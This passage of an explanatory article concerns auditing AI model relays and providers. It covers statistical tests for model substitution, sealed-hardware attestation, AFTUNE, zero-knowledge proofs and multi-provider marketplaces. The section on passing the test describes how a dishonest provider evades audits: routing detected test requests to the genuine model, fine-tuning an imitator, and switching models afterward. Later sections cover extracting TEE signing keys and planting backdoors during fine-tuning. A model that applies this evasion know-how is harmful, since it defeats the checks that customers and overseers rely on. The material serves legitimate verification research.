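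*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes an official warning about "relays", which resell access to models. On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security said that some relays pass off weak models as expensive ones and sell users' data to model developers for training. A criminal lawyer quoted in the article says that relays commonly report false token counts. The lawyer adds that some relays are cheap because they make their money by selling conversations, especially those in which customers write software. A research group that tested more than 400 relays found nine that inserted malicious code into replies.

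### Testing a model through its answers

A customer can often recognise a language model by its bias when asked to pick at random. Suppose the genuine model, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, says 7 in 60% of replies, and a cheaper model says 7 in 30%. Over 50 requests, the customer would expect about 30 sevens from the genuine model. If the customer got only 15, they could be fairly sure that something was different, because the genuine model would give 15 or fewer sevens less than once in 50,000 such tests.

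Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned this idea into an audit. They send the suspect service 250 requests that repeat five such questions, and compare the answers with stored ones from a service they trust. Each question gives a p-value, and a standard formula combines the five into one. The audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced. It detected most full swaps among 16 models, including swaps within the same family.

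A provider who swaps only some of the answers is harder to catch. If a share r of the answers comes from another model, and each test recognises such an answer with probability q, then the chance that m tests all miss it is

$$(1-rq)^m .$$

Suppose one answer in ten comes from the cheaper model (r = 0.1) and the test always recognises such an answer (q = 1). Then 22 tests miss the fraud with probability 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, or about one time in ten. If the test recognises only half of the substituted answers, 22 tests miss the fraud 32% of the time, and the clinic needs 45 tests to reduce that to about one time in ten.

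That calculation assumes that the genuine model never gives a suspicious answer. If it does so 1% of the time, a clinic that raises the alarm at the first suspicious answer in 22 would wrongly accuse an honest provider about 20% of the time. The clinic therefore has to wait for several suspicious answers, which takes more requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that the number of tests needed depends on how distinctive the cheaper model is. If some of its answers are ones the genuine model would almost never give, halving the share of answers that come from the cheaper model roughly doubles the number of tests. If the two models are very similar, halving that share quadruples the number.

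They also simulated gateways that swapped 30% of their answers, using real replies from 17 models. With 80 requests, their audit caught 85% of the swaps on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were too hard to tell apart because the two models were closely related or the advertised model's answers were not distinctive enough.

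### Honest settings that look like fraud

Providers also change a model's answers for legitimate reasons, by setting the *temperature*, which controls how random the wording is, discouraging repetition, or adding standing instructions. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes of this kind could make an unchanged model fail their audit. A failed test therefore shows that the service differs from the reference, but it does not show the cause.

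*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect a swapped model when the advertised model's weights are public. The auditor sends ordinary requests and runs the advertised model locally to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. An unusual sampling temperature makes all the replies slightly more or less surprising, while a swapped model adds a few that are much more surprising. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. To decide how high this count must be to trigger an alarm, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible settings.

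With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, this test wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits across 26 real endpoints. When one reply in ten came from another model, it detected this in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 test cases. Two earlier tests, once adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, never detected a swap of that size.

The other three cases show that the result is fragile. Each replaced a Qwen model with its predecessor of the same size. In one, where the predecessor ran on its developer's own platform, the audit never detected a 10% swap, even with 400 requests. It detected the same predecessor 69% of the time when another company served it.

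### How a provider can pass the test

A relay reads every request, so it can watch for tests. Few people other than auditors ask for a random number 50 times, and the relay can send those requests to the genuine model and the clinic's letters to the cheap one. Miao and colleagues include such a relay in their threat model. An audit made of ordinary requests, like *API-TAIL*, is harder to spot, but it needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models.

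The provider can also make cheating harder to detect by substituting models less often. When one reply in 20 came from the older Qwen model, *API-TAIL* flagged at most 19% of audits of 200 requests. A determined provider could instead train the cheap model to imitate the expensive one's distinctive behavior. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a 2026 attack called GhostPrint that fine-tunes a weaker model until it passes as a stronger one. A relay can also switch models after passing an audit.

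The audits for closed models also have a practical weakness, because they need trustworthy answers from the real model for comparison. Many people use a reseller because they can't buy from the developer, so they would have to rely on reference answers that somebody else had collected.

None of these tests checks the bill, shows who has read the data, or helps the clinic find out whether the provider fine-tuned its model as agreed. To check the fine-tuning, the clinic could plant a few secret questions with odd answers among its training examples and ask the model those questions afterwards, much as a model owner plants a watermark. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing scheme of this kind, vTune, but points out that it catches only a provider who skipped the fine-tuning altogether, so one who did half the agreed training might well pass.

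### Sealed hardware and the people who can open it

Stronger checks need the provider's help. The most practical check uses a *trusted execution environment*, a processor feature that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel's older SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine.

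The customer relies on *remote attestation*. When the sealed environment starts, the processor calculates a hash, or checksum, of the software inside it and signs the hash with a key that only genuine chips have. The clinic checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. Only if both checks succeed does it send its letters, encrypted so that they can be read only inside the environment.

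This used to be impractical for language models, which need graphics processors (GPUs), but Nvidia's Hopper GPUs now support it. Zhou and colleagues report that the protection slows most language model requests by less than 7%, and hardly slows large models at all. Apple already uses attested hardware for its Private Cloud Compute service. Unlike the statistical tests, this approach also protects the clinic's letters from the provider, but only if the provider chooses to offer it.

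Ordinary attestation covers the software only at the moment it starts. An intruder who exploits a bug later can replace the weights or send requests to a smaller model in the same virtual machine without changing the signed hash. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes EVOLVE, which adds a monitor that checks nearly every write to memory while the model runs. The customer gets signed evidence that only the requested model produced the answer. Requests took 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. The paper doesn't show EVOLVE working on a language model.

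Attestation also depends on nobody getting the signing key out of the chip. Duy and colleagues reviewed many attacks that extract secrets from sealed environments by watching side effects of the computation. Physical attacks are a more direct threat. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. They built the device for less than $1,000 and used it to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for software that isn't running in a sealed environment. The researchers showed that this also undermines the protection on Nvidia's GPUs.

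Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, as is common in this field. This is reasonable when the attacker is a hacker or another customer of the same cloud, but much less so here, because the provider owns the servers and can open them. The clinic would be safer if the model's provider rented its machines from a separate cloud company, since the two would then have to cooperate to cheat.

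### Checking a sample of the fine-tuning

Training a large model inside a sealed environment is often too slow or needs too much memory. AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues, March 2026) lets the provider train on ordinary GPUs and uses sealed hardware only to check the work afterwards. The clinic supplies the data and settings, and the provider publishes a hash of the base model. AFTUNE assumes the provider may tamper with anything outside the sealed environment and that the clinic will never see the weights.

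A model computes in layers, each passing numbers to the next, and training repeats this over many steps. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, such as four layers over eight steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the clinic. After training, the clinic picks some blocks at random. A sealed environment recalculates them from the saved inputs and checks that the results match the saved outputs, apart from small rounding differences.

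The provider has to send the hashes before knowing which blocks the clinic will choose. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the clinic checks ten, it catches the provider about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Detection therefore depends on how many blocks the provider has to falsify. Jin and colleagues calculated these chances for fine-tuning a Llama model with eight billion weights on 2,048 examples:

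| What the provider does | What the clinic checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaces the whole model at one step | 20% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Swaps a tenth of the examples for malicious ones | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Swaps a tenth of the examples for malicious ones | 10% of the blocks that receive the examples | 97.8% |
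| Alters a tenth of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

AFTUNE is good at catching a provider who skips work to save money, because the provider has to skip a lot of it. It is weaker against a provider who makes one small, deliberate change, such as planting a backdoor. A worried clinic can check every block instead of relying on luck, but this takes much longer.

On the largest model tested, with 14 billion weights, training took 11% to 28% longer. Storage may be a bigger obstacle, since 2,048 examples required 179 to 304 gigabytes. For a clinic with 20,000 letters, the provider would have to keep roughly two to three terabytes until the audit was over. Checking one block took half a minute to two minutes, though several sealed environments can work at once.

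AFTUNE can check individual answers in the same way, but only if the provider runs the model with 32-bit numbers. With a common 16-bit format, rounding differences were so large that a provider could hide deliberate changes among them. Jin and colleagues think such changes would be hard to calculate in the time it takes to answer a customer, but don't regard that as a guarantee. Because the main computation runs on ordinary GPUs, AFTUNE doesn't stop the provider from reading the clinic's letters.

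### Proofs that need no special hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the provider show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then attaches a proof to each answer that anyone can check. The clinic has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, and the provider gains nothing by tampering with the hardware.

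These proofs take a long time to produce. Zhou and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM takes less than 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion weights. According to Jin and colleagues, each proof covers a single token. At 15 minutes per token, proving a 200-token letter would take 50 hours.

Proofs of training take even longer to produce. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training, even for logistic regression, the simple method in the earlier loan example. If a model trained in one minute, its proof would take about nine hours to three days. A newer system, VeriLoRA, handles language models, but only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added tables. Proof of learning, the replayable training log for ownership disputes, requires much less computation, but attackers have forged such logs.

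Some schemes are faster but provide weaker evidence. In TOPLOC, the provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers to each answer, and a verifier who has the model's weights can check it. CoIn lets an auditor check the number of hidden reasoning tokens and look for padding, with detection rates of up to 94.7%, but it can't confirm that the promised model generated those tokens.

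A proof also doesn't stop the provider from reading the clinic's letters. Hiding them requires a different kind of cryptography, in which several servers compute on scrambled pieces of the data. PUMA, a three-server system, took about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights, and it assumes that all three servers follow the protocol.

| Approach | Whom or what the clinic must trust | Cost | Largest demonstration | Hides data from the provider |
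|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inside a sealed GPU environment | The chip makers, and whoever can touch the machine | Under 7% for most requests | Attested hardware is in commercial use at Apple | Yes |
| AFTUNE | The sealed environment that does the checks | 11–28% more training time, plus storage | 14 billion weights | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Cryptography | Up to 15 minutes per token | 13 billion weights | No |
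| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Cryptography | 518–4,200 times the training time for logistic regression | Small added tables in language models | No |

The sealed GPU is the only option in this table that hides the clinic's letters from the provider. But it and AFTUNE both rely on sealed hardware, so a machine owner who extracts the signing key can defeat either one.

### Marketplaces that spread the trust

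A marketplace can ask several providers instead of verifying one. In *Dropbear* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2022), the clinic sends a scan to a group of models that do the same job but belong to different owners, each of whom runs their model on their own machines. The machines compare their results, and if at least two thirds agree within a set tolerance, the clinic gets the answer with a signed certificate of the agreement.

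Suppose four models give probabilities of 0.91, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.10 that a scan is suspicious, and the tolerance is 0.1. The first three agree, so the clinic can ignore the fourth, whether its owner is dishonest or its model is bad. If the honest models had given 0.91, 0.70 and 0.93, only two would agree and there would be no certificate. The clinic could raise the tolerance, but that would give a dishonest owner more room to shift the result.

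Dropbear handled nearly 800 requests a second with standard image classifiers on 32 GPUs. Its main drawback is that several models have to process every scan and each model's owner sees it, so the clinic gives up privacy to gain reliability. The design also assumes the owners are independent. If three of them had fine-tuned the same backdoored model from Hugging Face, all three might return the same wrong answer and certify it. Dropbear suits classifiers better than chatbots, because even two language models that had not been tampered with would rarely write identical letters.

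*Golden Grain* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2020) addresses the sale of a model rather than its answers. It treats both parties as potentially malicious, since the seller may exaggerate the model's accuracy or deliver a different model, and the buyer may take the model and refuse to pay. It replaces the trusted middleman with a blockchain, a public record that no single party can alter.

The seller first locks the model into a sealed environment on their own computer, and only then receives the test examples. This order stops the seller from substituting a model fitted to the test. The sealed environment measures the model's accuracy and records it on the blockchain, where a program uses it to set the price. A buyer deposits the money, and the seller gets it only if the buyer can retrieve the tested model.

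Weng and colleagues built a prototype on the Ethereum blockchain and tested it with three standard datasets. To allow for attacks on sealed hardware, they assumed that a seller might see everything inside it except the signing key. But the later physical attacks extract that key, and here the seller has the computer at home, so a seller could get the key and fake any accuracy they liked.

### A faithful run of a harmful program

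All these checks compare what happened with what the parties agreed. Suppose the clinic agrees to a training program that hides patients' records in the weights. Attestation would confirm that this program ran, AFTUNE would find every block correct, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid. The model would also get a good score and price on Golden Grain, since hiding the records barely affects accuracy. As in the bank's case, the agreement also has to cover the random numbers used in training.

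Dropbear is a partial exception because it compares the models' answers without checking how each owner produced them. A backdoor in one model is of little use if the other models give different answers. But this comparison protects only the answers, so an owner whose model leaks its training data can still take part.

A seller who uses sealed hardware to keep the code secret gives the clinic only a signed hash of a program the clinic has never read. The hash becomes useful once an independent reviewer has read the program and published a verdict with its hash, because every later customer can then check that the same program is running.
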